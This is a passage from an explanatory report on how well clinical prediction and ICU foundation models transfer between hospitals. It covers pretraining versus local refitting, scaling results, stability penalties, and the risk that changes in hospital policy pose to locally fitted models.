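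The rule may not extend to very different hospitals. If a predictor's relation to the outcome differs in the target hospital, data from more patients elsewhere only makes the estimate of the wrong relation more precise. More adult data would probably help the children's hospital little, though data from other children's hospitals could help a lot.

Adapting a foundation model to the target hospital may raise its value well beyond these figures. In a test at the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart, an adapted ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, according to a talk abstract from CAIM (2026), a medical AI center in Vienna. This would mean that outside data can still help beyond the 10,000 to 50,000 patients at which they stopped helping in the nine-database study. But the abstract gives no scores and does not name the type of local model, so the gain could come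 partly from a better architecture. The speaker, Moritz Fuchs, also co-authored the ICareFM paper.

Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, held the architecture fixed. They pretrained a network to forecast measurements in two databases and then refitted it to predict death in another. Their results for MIMIC-III may be too favorable, because MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital, was in the pretraining data. eICU is the cleaner test. These are the AuPRCs there, after pretraining on both versions of MIMIC:

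| eICU training stays | Pretrained, all layers refitted | Pretrained, final layer refitted | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.284 | 0.254 | 0.209 |
| 5,000 | 0.339 | 0.291 | 0.301 |
| 9,000 | 0.352 | 0.295 | 0.316 |

The fully refitted network did better with 5,000 stays than a network trained from scratch did with 9,000. Refitting only the final layer was worse than training from scratch at both larger sizes. Pardo and colleagues likewise found that the layers that process measurements over time needed local adjustment. On MIMIC-IV, the benefit of pretraining had almost disappeared by 9,000 stays (0.388 against 0.384). The comparison did not include boosted trees, which often perform better than neural networks on such data.

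Several other pretrained models also needed local data. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports that its model averaged an AUROC of only about 0.65 when moved unchanged from MIMIC-IV to other databases, and that refitting raised AUROC by 0.20 to 0.25. In every outside database except eICU, refitting on 30% of the local data beat training from scratch on all of it.

Larger models alone do not solve the problem. In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), the AUROC for readmission rose from 0.679 with one million parameters to 0.740 with nine million, then stayed between 0.739 and 0.747 in models with up to 256 million. The source of the training data also matters. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* found that a model trained on Stanford data transferred significantly better to MIMIC than a model trained on data from SickKids, a Canadian children's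 hospital. The Stanford model also transferred better to SickKids than a model trained on MIMIC did.

Large labeled data sets from elsewhere can sometimes replace local ones. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* compared refitting models on Boston records with refitting them on New York records to predict readmission in Boston. A language model built for hospital use did 1.2 points better with the Boston data, whereas a general language model did 2.5 points better with the New York data, probably because the New York data set was larger.

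When a hospital has plenty of local data, pretraining adds less. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a model from Stanford to summarize the records of an Italian hospital, then trained local models on about 65,000 admissions to predict length of stay. The summaries explained 70.5% of the variation, compared with 68.5% for simple counts of diagnoses, tests and other codes. In rehabilitation and oncology, the counts did slightly better. But when Nicora and colleagues trained on older admissions and tested on admissions from the pandemic, the summaries' advantage grew to about 4 points (65.0% against 60.8%).

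### Where invariance could still help

A hospital can combine invariance with local data by using a stability method to produce the outside model that it then refits. In the example with one predictor, reducing the difference between the outside and local coefficients from 0.10 to 0.07 makes the outside model worth about 204 local patients instead of 100. This cuts the extra error after refitting by nearly half for a hospital with 25 patients, but by less than a tenth for one with 1,000.

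In its best cases, the anchor penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the outside model. If the square-root rule also held for those models, getting the same gain from more data alone would take four times as many outside patients. The doubling depended on a well-chosen γ, but a small local sample helps to find one. When refitting, Londschien and colleagues chose γ together with α or d by cross-validation on the local patients.

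A foundation model also gains from many different hospitals in its training data. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested whether information about when and how often staff take measurements improves predictions. For models trained on MIMIC-IV, this information improved predictions in Boston, where MIMIC-IV was collected, but not in eICU, and it made them worse when each eICU hospital was weighted equally. For models trained on eICU, it helped in unseen eICU hospitals and in MIMIC-IV, even with only 7,762 training patients. Variety among the training hospitals therefore seems to matter apart from the number of patients. A penalty for instability might add to this benefit when a few large hospitals dominate the training data.

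### When local habits change

Refitting makes a model fit the target hospital as it was when the data arose, including its local habits. Suppose hospital A from the two-hospital example trains its own model on infection load (X1) and test ordering (X2), then adopts a new testing policy under which test orders depend much less on how ill a patient is:

| Mean squared error in hospital A | Before the change (s² = 0.25) | After the change (s² = 9) |
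|---|---|---|
| Local model (0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2) | 0.20 | 5.80 |
| Halfway to the stable rule (0.6·X1 + 0.4·X2) | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Stable rule (X1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Data from more past patients would not protect the hospital against a policy change, and cross-validation on those data would favor the local model. Testing on the most recent year helps only if the policy has already changed by then.

Leaving out predictors that reflect staff decisions limits this risk, and Bohlen and colleagues excluded medications, treatment choices and reasons for admission. The hospital can also shrink its coefficients towards a stable outside model more strongly than cross-validation suggests. This lowers accuracy somewhat now but makes the drop smaller if practice changes.

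After a major change, even a hospital with 30,000 past patients has few treated under the new policy, so an outside model may become useful again. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) examined such a change at the University of Chicago Medical Center during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its model transferred poorly for ICU admission and the start of mechanical ventilation, which depend partly on hospital policy and free beds. Refitting on the first 5% of the pandemic data improved both predictions, even though those data came from March and April 2020, when hospital operations were badly disrupted. It did not recover all of the lost performance.
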